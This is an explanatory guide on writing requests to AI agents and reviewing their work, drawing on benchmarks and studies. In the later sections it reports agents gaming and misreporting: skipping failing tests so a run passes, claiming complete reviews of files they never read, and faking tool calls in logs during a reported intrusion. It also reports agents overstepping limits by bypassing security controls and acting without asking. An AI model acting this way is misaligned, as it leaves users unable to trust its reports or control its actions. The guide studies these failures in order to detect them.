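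Rewriting the request is usually the best choice when the user already knows the missing information, because adding a sentence takes less effort than dealing with an interruption later. It is also the safest choice for constraints, since an agent rarely asks about a rule it doesn't know exists.

A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it and can tell what would change if it were wrong. The agent should write "I counted sales by payment date and left out refunds", which the manager can object to immediately, rather than "I made some reasonable assumptions about the data", which gives the manager nothing specific to object to. It should put this at the top of its reply, so that the manager sees it before anyone uses the figures.

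Showing the user relevant information can also work better than asking a question. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of collaboration between users and agents, includes preferences that users can express only after the agent shows them such information. For example, a manager may have no answer to "What layout would you like?" but may choose quickly between two sample tables.

Keeping track of how each gap was closed is useful for recurring work. *π-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, records whether the agent met an unstated requirement by itself, drew it out with a focused question, or left the user to supply it. Requirements the user keeps having to supply belong in the next request.

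### When a question is worth the interruption

Pu and colleagues list three costs of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. They argue that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs, but they leave a formal rule to future work. A simple version is to ask when

p × h × L > c

where *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *h* is the chance that an answer would fix the problem, *L* is the cost of a wrong result and *c* is the cost of the question.

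As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a wrong report takes 90 minutes to discover and correct, an answer has an 80% chance of helping, and a question costs the user 5 minutes. If the agent has a 30% chance of guessing wrong, the question is worth

0.30 × 0.8 × 90 = 21.6 minutes

so the agent should ask. If the chance is only 4%, the question is worth

0.04 × 0.8 × 90 = 2.9 minutes

and the agent should go ahead. The break-even point is about 7%.

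A clearly stated assumption changes the result by reducing the time lost to a mistake. If the manager would notice the mistake straight away and the agent could fix it in 10 minutes, the question in the first case is worth only 2.4 minutes, and the agent can go on without asking. This doesn't apply if the agent has already emailed the report, and none of this arithmetic applies to gaps flagged for irreversible harm.

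The rule is closely related to LHAW's priority score, in which criticality corresponds roughly to *L* and guessability to 1 − *p*. *h* is probably the least certain number. LHAW's results on MCP-Atlas show how much *h* depends on the gap. The table gives pass@3 averaged over five models.

| Type of gap | Agent works alone | Agent can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 10% | 63% |
| Divergent (some runs succeed) | 65% | 73% |
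| Benign | 94% | 94% |

Being able to ask made no difference on average when the gap was benign. On the outcome-critical requests, it recovered about 60% of the successes lost by removing the information, but only about a quarter on the equivalent office tasks in TheAgentCompany. Both figures include runs in which the agent asked nothing or asked the wrong thing, so the answer to a well-aimed question probably helps more often. But if *h* were 0.25, the question in the first example would be worth only 6.8 minutes, barely more than the time it takes.

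The rule also treats each gap separately, so it undervalues asking about several at once. Suppose a report has two gaps, each with a 30% chance of a wrong guess, and either mistake ruins it. The chance of a bad report is 51%. If the answers always help, asking about one gap lowers that chance to 30% and saves 18.9 minutes on average. Asking about both saves 45.9 minutes, more than twice as much, and the user may need to stop work only once.

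Interruptions burden some users more than others, and agents can adjust to this if someone tells them. Pu and colleagues added one of three descriptions of the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions, then compared its work on MCP-Atlas over 300 runs with its work under the original instructions. The gain is the increase, over working alone, in the average share of intermediate checks the agent passed.

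| Description of the user | Questions | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: waiting to answer, so don't guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Standard: working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Original instructions: no description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Busy executive: interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the executive less than half as many questions as it asked the supervisor but kept about two-thirds of the benefit. It chose fairly sensibly which questions to drop, asking 0.99 questions per run about outcome-critical gaps with the supervisor and 0.22 about benign gaps with the executive. A user can get a similar effect by writing something like "I'm in meetings until three, so interrupt me only if a wrong guess would change the totals." However, the agent's instructions in this experiment already warned that information might be missing,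 so an agent without that warning may ask fewer questions.

Users may also stop answering. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes training an assistant with simulated users, some of whom run out of patience. An agent that may get only one answer should ask its most valuable question first.

### Which information is worth most

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which missing details most reduce an agent's performance on coding tasks. They had GPT-5 rewrite each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified three times, leaving out different kinds of information. An agent running the model Seed OSS 36B then tried 700 of these rewrites without asking questions. It resolved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

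Most rewrites lacked more than one kind of information, so the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide the effect among the missing kinds. The method adds the kinds of information one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes a statistical model's prediction of success.

Suppose the predicted chance of success is 20% with neither an error message nor the expected behaviour, 40% with only the error message, 30% with only the expected behaviour, and 60% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 25 points. The expected behaviour adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 15. The two values add up to the 40-point difference between having neither and having both.

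The table shows how much of the total influence each kind of information had in the study.

| Information | Example | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message, or what the wrong output looks like | 34.0% |
| Implementation details | Which approach the fix should take | 18.4% |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 16.3% |
| Steps to reproduce | The command that triggers the bug | 14.3% |
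| Expected behaviour | What the program should return instead | 10.5% |
| External references | What a linked document says | 6.5% |

The ranking is only approximate because the confidence intervals overlap. The values measure how strongly each kind of information changed the predictions, but not in which direction. An error message plausibly helps, since it often points to the faulty code, but the ranking doesn't prove it.

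The researchers also conclude that the information people leave out most often is not the information that matters most, but their evidence for this is inconsistent. According to the text, 65% of the underspecified issues they examined lacked the expected behaviour and 33% lacked error information, but their table of categories reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information was both the most commonly missing and the most influential.

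The Shapley ranking puts the expected behaviour below the steps to reproduce and the environment, whereas *RealSWE* found the opposite. The bug reports in *RealSWE* still described the problem, so it doesn't show how the expected behaviour compares with error information. Someone reporting a bug would do well to include both what happened and what should have happened.

File locations seem to matter less for stronger agents. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that agents obtained details about the error or the expected behaviour in nearly every conversation, but obtained file locations in only 9–31% of tasks, depending on the model.

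| Model | Resolved without file locations | Resolved with file locations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55.4% | 52.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 37.9% | 59.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.3% | 6.3% |

Qwen often searched the code again even after the user had told it where to look. Each agent chose when to ask for locations, so these comparisons are only suggestive. They also can't show how much the details about behaviour helped, because almost every run had them. But unlike a file's location, what the user wants the program to do may not be anywhere in the code.

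### Questions that people can answer

A question about important information doesn't help if the user can't answer it. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues called a question answerable if the shortened issue lacked the requested information but the original contained it. They compared answerable questions from GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano with unanswerable ones and found four fairly small differences.

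| Answerable questions tend to | Easier to answer | Harder to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for evidence the user can share | "Share the stack trace" | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Ask for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
| Ask for as little as possible | "Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this" | "Describe your entire architecture" |
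| Ask for something the user can do or see | "Run pytest -v and share output" | "What would happen if you refactored?" |

The original issue doesn't include everything the user knows. The person who reported a bug could probably answer many questions about their preferences that they didn't think to address.

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward was the average of four scores, which measured whether the questions were new, specific, answerable and about influential information. CLARITI asked its questions once, before the agent started work, and GPT-5 simulated the user.

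On 250 shortened issues, the agent resolved 22.4% without any answers, 35.6% with answers to GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with answers to CLARITI's. With the full issues, it resolved 41.6%. CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three tasks, but it asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per task compared with GPT-5's 5.1. More than a quarter of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with a tenth of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was better at detecting gaps that require a deep understanding of the code to find.

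Only about 37% of either model's questions were answerable. The researchers argue that unanswerable questions harm the agent by filling its context with useless text. When they left answerability out of the training reward, the agent's resolve rate fell to 24.4%. But the share of answerable questions fell only slightly, to 34.1%. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable about as often and produced a resolve rate of 29.6%, so something else about the questions must also have changed.

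Pu and colleagues studied what went wrong when agents questioned the simulated user in LHAW. A model checked each run for seven kinds of fault, and a run could have several. The results in the table are averages over five models.

| Fault | All runs with questions | Failed runs with questions |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly worded questions | 67% | 71% |
| Questions about the wrong thing | 41% | 59% |
| Too few questions | 26% | 48% |
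| Too many questions | 19% | 27% |
| Misunderstood answers | 17% | 25% |
| Answers not used properly | 11% | 23% |
| Poor timing | 2% | 3% |

The most common wording fault was putting several questions into one. Poor wording may not matter much, because it was almost as common in all runs as in failed ones. GPT-5.2 had wording faults in 97% of its runs with questions, but it gained more from asking than any other model on SWE-Bench Pro and tied for the largest gain on MCP-Atlas. Asking about the wrong thing or asking too little was much more common when the task failed.

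An agent with several questions can make them easy to answer by numbering them and offering likely answers. For example, "Which attendance file should I use, April or May?" is better than "What file?"

### Writing acceptance criteria and constraints

A good acceptance criterion names something another person can look at and states what they should find. For example, the vague criterion "The report must be accurate" could be replaced with "The total must match September's total in the finance ledger", which would also catch an agent that had added up orders instead of payments.

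One way to write criteria is to imagine a polished but wrong result, then describe the check that would catch it. The check should compare the work with something the agent didn't produce, such as an official total, an earlier report or an existing test. The criterion should also state what to do if the check fails, because an agent may otherwise change the figures until they match.

A constraint should name the exact action and the thing it applies to. For example, "don't name any customers" is clearer than "be careful with customer data", which leaves the agent to decide what careful means. It helps to think separately about what to forbid, what needs approval and what to protect.

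The sales manager's original request was:

> Pull together last month's sales numbers and send them to the team.

A repaired version could be:

> Make a table of September sales by region for the sales team. Count a sale when the payment arrives, not when the customer orders. Use the spreadsheet in the shared folder where finance corrects the database. The table is finished when it has one row for each of our five regions and its total matches the finance ledger, which shows $412,600 for September. If the totals differ, tell me by how much and don't adjust any figures. Don't name any customers or change the spreadsheet. Save the email to the sales team's mailing list as a draft for me to send. For anything else that's unclear, make a sensible choice and list it at the top of your reply.

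The manager includes the ledger total because the agent can't open the ledger. Having the total lets the agent discover a problem early, but a careless agent could also force its result to match. A more cautious manager could leave the total out and compare it with the result afterwards.

The new request doesn't mention colours, column widths or the order of the work. The manager would accept any reasonable choice on these, and the last sentence requires the agent to report its choices.

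### When more detail doesn't help

Some coding tools now write a detailed specification with the user before writing any code. This lets the user correct misunderstandings early, but more questions and longer specifications don't reliably produce better results.

*The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026) introduces a benchmark called SpecBench, which measures how well agents help users write specifications. The agent gets a brief software request, the user's earlier conversations and a limited number of questions. It then has to predict the user's design preferences and write the specification. (A separate benchmark, also called *SpecBench* (2026), tests whether agents can identify deficiencies in specifications.)

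Gemini CLI stopped asking questions early, even when told to continue until it was confident, and its results sometimes got worse with more rounds of questions. Claude Code and Cursor CLI usually asked as many questions as they could, but this didn't necessarily improve their specifications. The benchmark's developers also built an agent called Buddy, which lists the main design decisions and uses simulated users to predict the answers from past conversations. It asks the real user only about the most uncertain decisions. The developers report that Buddy asked far fewer questions and scored highest, but an independent test would be more convincing. The benchmark scores only the specification, not the software built from it.

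A better description can still lead to worse work if the agent has trouble using it. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, studied 189 tasks that require a specification in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer who had the reference solution, then wrote a clearer description for another model to translate into Lean. It could ask up to three questions in one version of the experiment and up to ten in another.

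With GPT-5.6 as the translator, the success rate rose by as much as 6.3 percentage points, to 65.6%, a net gain of 12 tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 translated for itself, it solved fewer tasks than it had from the original descriptions, whichever limit applied. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best results without clarification, but it also did worse when allowed up to ten questions. The largest losses were in the conditions that a program's output must meet. The simulated developer knew the right answers, so at least part of the problem was carrying them through to the final result.

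The length of a specification is also a poor guide to its quality. In *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents*, Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues (2026) asked several coding tools to build a program that converts Oracle database scripts to PostgreSQL. Amazon's Kiro wrote a specification of about 1,597 lines, and Google's Gemini wrote one of about 193. The researchers then had tools build the program from each other's specifications and tested the resulting programs on 1,802 scripts. The table shows how many converted scripts were valid SQL.

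| Tool that wrote the code | Kiro's long specification | Gemini's short specification |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini | 0% (2.3% when repeated) | 45.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.4% | 63.0% |

All three tools produced more valid SQL from the short specification, including Kiro, which had written the long one. However, Copilot's output was slightly closer to the reference scripts when it used Kiro's long specification. Valid SQL can also do the wrong thing, and hardly any of the scripts ran in the test database without changes.

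Having a tool rewrite the specification before coding had mixed results. Gemini's share of valid scripts rose to 43.6% when it rewrote Kiro's specification, but Copilot's fell from 43.4% to 14.1% when it did the same. Users who ask an agent to restate a request should therefore check the restatement before the agent relies on it.

The study can't show that length itself caused the difference, because the two specifications also differed in content and structure. Each result seems to come from a single program, so testing it on many scripts doesn't show how much a second attempt would vary. Only one combination was repeated, Gemini with Kiro's specification, and its score for text overlap with the reference scripts was 0.68 the first time and 0.035 the second.

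A request is over-specified when it sets details that the user doesn't care about or that the agent could decide better. These details take time to write, and each one can contradict another or distract from a limit that matters. For example, telling the agent to calculate the regional totals with a pivot table could rule out a simpler method for no benefit. If the user would accept a result that ignored an instruction, they can delete the instruction or mark it as a preference.

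The decision rule can also help the user decide whether to write a clarifying sentence, using the time it takes to write in place of the time a question takes. In the earlier example with a 4% chance of a wrong guess, an answer would save an average of 2.9 minutes, which is too little to justify a 5-minute interruption but easily enough to justify a sentence that takes 20 seconds to write. For a monthly report, the user can write that sentence once and reuse it, as long as they check now and then that it is still true.

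## Checking finished work when the request was weak

Users send some requests without filling the gaps, either because nobody rated the request or because they decided to take the risk. A poor rating is still useful once the work is finished, because the reviewer can use it to decide how thoroughly to check the result and where to start. If the request was weak, the reviewer first has to find out which problem the agent solved, whereas with a clear request they can go almost straight to checking whether the work is correct.

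### Inherent risk

Auditors face a similar decision when they plan how closely to examine a company's accounts. The international standard ISA 315, which the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020) reproduces, defines inherent risk as the susceptibility of an item in the accounts to a significant error before anyone considers the controls. Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls won't prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it as well. Treated as probabilities, the three multiply:

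chance of an undetected error = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For a delegated task, inherent risk is the chance that the agent gets the result wrong, control risk is the chance that its own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the reviewer misses it too. An agent that misreads a request usually bases its tests on the same misreading, so control risk for that kind of error is close to 100%. In that case, only the reviewer's checks can substantially lower the overall risk.

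ISA 315 names five inherent risk factors, and most have a rough counterpart in delegation.

| Factor | Example from auditing | Counterpart in a request to an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A measurement that involves complex processes | A report that combines several sources |
| Subjectivity | Many acceptable ways to make an estimate | "A suitable summary", with no test of what is suitable |
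| Change | A new IT system for financial reporting | A database that the company reorganized last week |
| Uncertainty | A pending lawsuit | A total that depends on unconfirmed payments |
| Bias or fraud | Pressure to reach a profit target | An agent whose training may have rewarded work that looks finished |

According to the *First-Time Implementation Guide* (2022) from the IAASB, the board that issues the standard, auditors place each risk on a spectrum by how likely an error is and how large it could be, and must assess inherent risk and control risk separately. A reviewer can do the same by rating the request before looking at the agent's list of passed tests. *Key Concept 4 Spectrum of Inherent Risk*, from the auditing software company Audit Assistant, cites the standard's rule that higher inherent risk calls for more persuasive evidence. This rule is also the main lesson for delegation.

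The comparison has limits. An auditor checks accounts against published rules, whereas a delegated task is judged by what the user wanted, which a weak request doesn't fully state. Auditors also examine somebody else's accounts, but a user often reviews work that went wrong because of their own wording. The five factors come from experience with financial statements, so they may not predict agents' failures.

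### Updating the estimate of failure

A rating becomes more useful when the reviewer combines it with how often the agent normally fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of an agent's finished tasks turn out to be wrong, and that a warning (a severity rating of 2 or 3) is three times as common among failures as among successes. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of failure by three:

odds before = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

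odds after = 0.25 × 3 = 0.75

chance of failure = 0.75 / 1.75 ≈ 43%

The estimated chance of failure depends as much on the agent's usual failure rate as on the warning. With the same multiplier, the estimate would be about 14% for an agent that normally fails 5% of the time and 75% for one that normally fails half the time.

The 20% applies to work the agent has finished and checked, so it already combines inherent risk and control risk. The remaining risk is therefore the estimate multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses a failure. If the user will accept a 5% chance of using a wrong result, the review has to be much better after a warning. The first row of the table also assumes that the warning appears on 60% of failures and 20% of successes.

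| Rating | Chance that the work is wrong | Share of failures the review may miss |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 11% | 45% |
| Not rated | 20% | 25% |
| Warning | 43% | 12% |

A quick read might be enough in the first case but probably not in the last.

### Where the multiplier comes from

The multiplier of three is only an example, and a team can't get its real multiplier from published studies. Many of them created gaps on purpose or selected requests because agents had failed on them, and the text of ordinary coding requests predicted failure only weakly. Results also depend on the agent, the harness and the codebase, and teams may rate severity differently. A team's own multiplier could be close to 1, in which case the warning would barely help predict failure.

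A simple record is enough to find out. For each task, the team notes the date, the kind of work, the model and harness, the severity of the request as sent, and the outcome. It helps to separate the ways in which work can fail: the agent solved the wrong problem, made a mistake on the right one, or broke a limit. After 100 tasks, the record might look like this:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
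| Warning | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| No warning | 8 | 64 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The warning appeared on 12 of 20 failures (60%) and 16 of 80 successes (20%), so the multiplier is three. The team can also read the 43% directly from the first row, since 12 of the 28 tasks with a warning failed. The multiplier is more useful when the base rate changes, for example after the team gives the agent harder work, though the multiplier may change then too.

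Even with 100 tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for this multiplier runs from about 1.7 to 5.3. With the base rate fixed at 20%, the chance of failure after a warning could be from 30% to 57%. A team with only a few recorded failures can still use the ratings to decide which work to check first, without estimating the probability of failure.

To keep the record reliable, somebody has to write down the rating before seeing the result, because a gap in the request looks obvious once it has caused a failure. The team also needs to check a random sample of the tasks without a warning as closely as those with one. If it overlooked four of the eight failures in the second row, it would count them as successes, and the multiplier would appear to be 3.9. ISA 315 requires auditors who reuse information from earlier audits to evaluate whether it is still relevant and reliable. The equivalent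 here is to start a new record, or at least mark the date, when the model or harness changes.

### The order of checks

A check of correctness assumes that the reviewer knows what the work was meant to do. After a weak request, this order is safer:

1. Write down the intended result before opening the agent's report. If somebody else made the request, ask them.
2. Look at the delivered work and describe the question it answers.
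3. Go through the gaps in the request and find out what the agent chose for each one.
4. Check whether the agent kept to the limits.
5. Check the work for errors.

The reviewer should start from the intended result, because reading the agent's report first makes the agent's interpretation seem natural. This order also saves time. If it takes 5 minutes to find out which problem the agent solved and 40 minutes to check the figures, a reviewer who finds a misreading early avoids the 40-minute check. But if the agent may have sent or deleted something, the reviewer should check that immediately, while it may still be possible to limit the damage.

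For each gap, the best evidence is something that would differ between the two readings. In the sales example, the manager could pick a large order that a customer placed in September and paid for in October. If the September total includes it, the agent counted orders rather than payments. Similarly, ISA 315 forbids auditors to design procedures that favour evidence confirming what they already have.

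Silent guesses tend to leave a few signs.

| Sign | Where to look | Sales example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made an assumption without stating it | Filters, date ranges and default values in the code or query | The query selects by order date, but the report doesn't explain how it counts a sale |
| Its tests follow its own reading | Where the tests' expected values come from | A test compares the total with the orders table |
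| The work answers a nearby request | Titles, units, and words from the request that have disappeared | The table's heading is "Orders by region" |

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of the last sign, which a user described on Reddit. The user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked them to be skipped. The test run then showed no failures, but the software was no better.

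An agent may have misunderstood the request even if none of these signs appear, so the reviewer should still check every serious gap in the request. Finding one guess that the agent didn't disclose is a reason to look harder for others. Auditors likewise have to revise their risk assessment when their checks turn up new evidence.

### Looking for broken limits in the log

As the AM-Bench results showed, an agent can complete a task and still break a limit. The finished work often doesn't reveal the violation, so the reviewer needs the action log, which records the commands the agent ran, the files it opened and the messages it sent.

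A reviewer can check some limits without the log, for example by seeing whether a report names customers or a spreadsheet has changed. But neither the finished work nor a list of changed files shows which confidential files the agent read or whether it sent a copy of a table to an outside service. For each limit, the reviewer can write down the actions that would break it and search the log for them. This is more practical than reading the whole log because, as Mittal and colleagues note, raw logs list what happened without relating it to what the user asked for.

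The log also has to be complete. An agent can hand parts of a task to subagents, which are further copies of a model working under it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that products store subagents' activity in different ways, and had to collect those records separately. A reviewer who opens only the main agent's log could miss the action that broke a limit.

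Logs can also be false. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The case was unusual, but it is a good reason to have the harness or the affected system record actions somewhere the agent can't edit.

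### How far to trust the agent's own report

Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents report their work accurately. They gave 12 models five review tasks: planning software work from a backlog, checking mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service's security, reviewing infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. All the files fit in the models' context. Each model tried each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

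The researchers compared the agents' reports with logs of what the agents had read. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether the final report disclosed the unread files. The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each set of files to measure what the agents missed.

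| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw part of every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The prompts had asked the agents to report how they scoped their review, so the lack of a request doesn't fully explain their silence about the unread files. Among the runs where the agent admitted no gap, only 37% had covered every file, so a report that mentioned no omissions was weak evidence of a complete review.

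The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, so a candid report doesn't mean better work, but the user can see from it what remains to be checked. The defect rates combine tasks of different difficulty. The proof review had more admissions and harder defects, so honesty alone doesn't explain the differences in the table.

In 1,200 further runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews but did not improve disclosure. Depending on the model, 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete did not disclose that they were incomplete.

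These rates probably overstate how often agents mislead users in everyday work. The researchers designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all tasks. The requests were clear about what to review, so the study measures whether agents report their work honestly, not how they handle gaps in a request.

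A second study, *Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), checked whether agents do what their instructions plainly tell them. It used the 87 tasks in SkillsBench, a benchmark in which agents produce files with the help of written instructions called skills. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted 509 separate directions, such as where to save a file or what to preserve, from the material the agents could see. On 14 other tasks, it had found 77 of the 81 directions that people had marked. The researchers then used evidence from each run to determine which directions the agent had followed.

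Seven models followed between 79.6% and 86.4% of the directions. Their pass rates on the benchmark's hidden tests were lower, from 52.9% to 71.3%, because a single error can fail a whole task. A clear request removes one source of failure, but the reviewer still has to check each stated requirement.

Li and colleagues also report that agents claimed to have finished more often than they passed, by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. The exact range is doubtful. They say every valid run ended with a claim of completion, so the gap should equal the failure rate, but it does for only three of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, failed 47.1% of its tasks, yet its reported gap is 33.3 points. Both the reported gaps and the failure rates show that an agent's claim to have finished was a poor guide to whether its work would pass.

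The researchers then tested a system called SpecHarness, which accepts an agent's claim that it has finished only after separate programs confirm the mandatory requirements they can check. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and can repair its work. The average pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%, and the share of runs that were accepted but failed the hidden tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%. SpecHarness used about 1.5 times as many tokens. The researchers developed the system themselves, and their results don't separate the effects of checking, feedback and repair. SpecHarness also doesn't enforce ambiguous or subjective requirements, so a person still has to judge what a weak request meant.

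Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used GPT-5.1 to find descriptions of agents carrying out tasks in ways the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress |
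| Adherence | 26.8% | Departing from a plan the user had approved |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting an action that the agent never took |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Doing something consequential without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than the evidence allows |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing customers' names |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passing a check without achieving its purpose |

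These shares don't show how common the failures are, because people tend to post about unusual or annoying experiences, and most of the posts came from communities interested in coding or running their own models. When two researchers labelled a sample of posts by hand, they found that 95% of the model's labels were right, but that it had caught only 66% of the failures. None of the 23 categories specifically covers misreading an unclear request, so the study can't show how often that happens.

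Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five of the categories. Users tended to rate the more severe categories as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These severe, hard-to-notice categories included bypassing security controls, acting without asking, and reporting actions that never took place. This supports checking the log for serious failures even when the result looks fine.

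However, part of the correlation may reflect inexperience. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than users who had only imagined it. Failures that few users have experienced could therefore seem more serious and harder to notice than they are. But people can't report a failure they never noticed. Only 1 of 14 users said that an agent had exposed their information, and the survey doesn't show how many of the other 13 would have known if one had.
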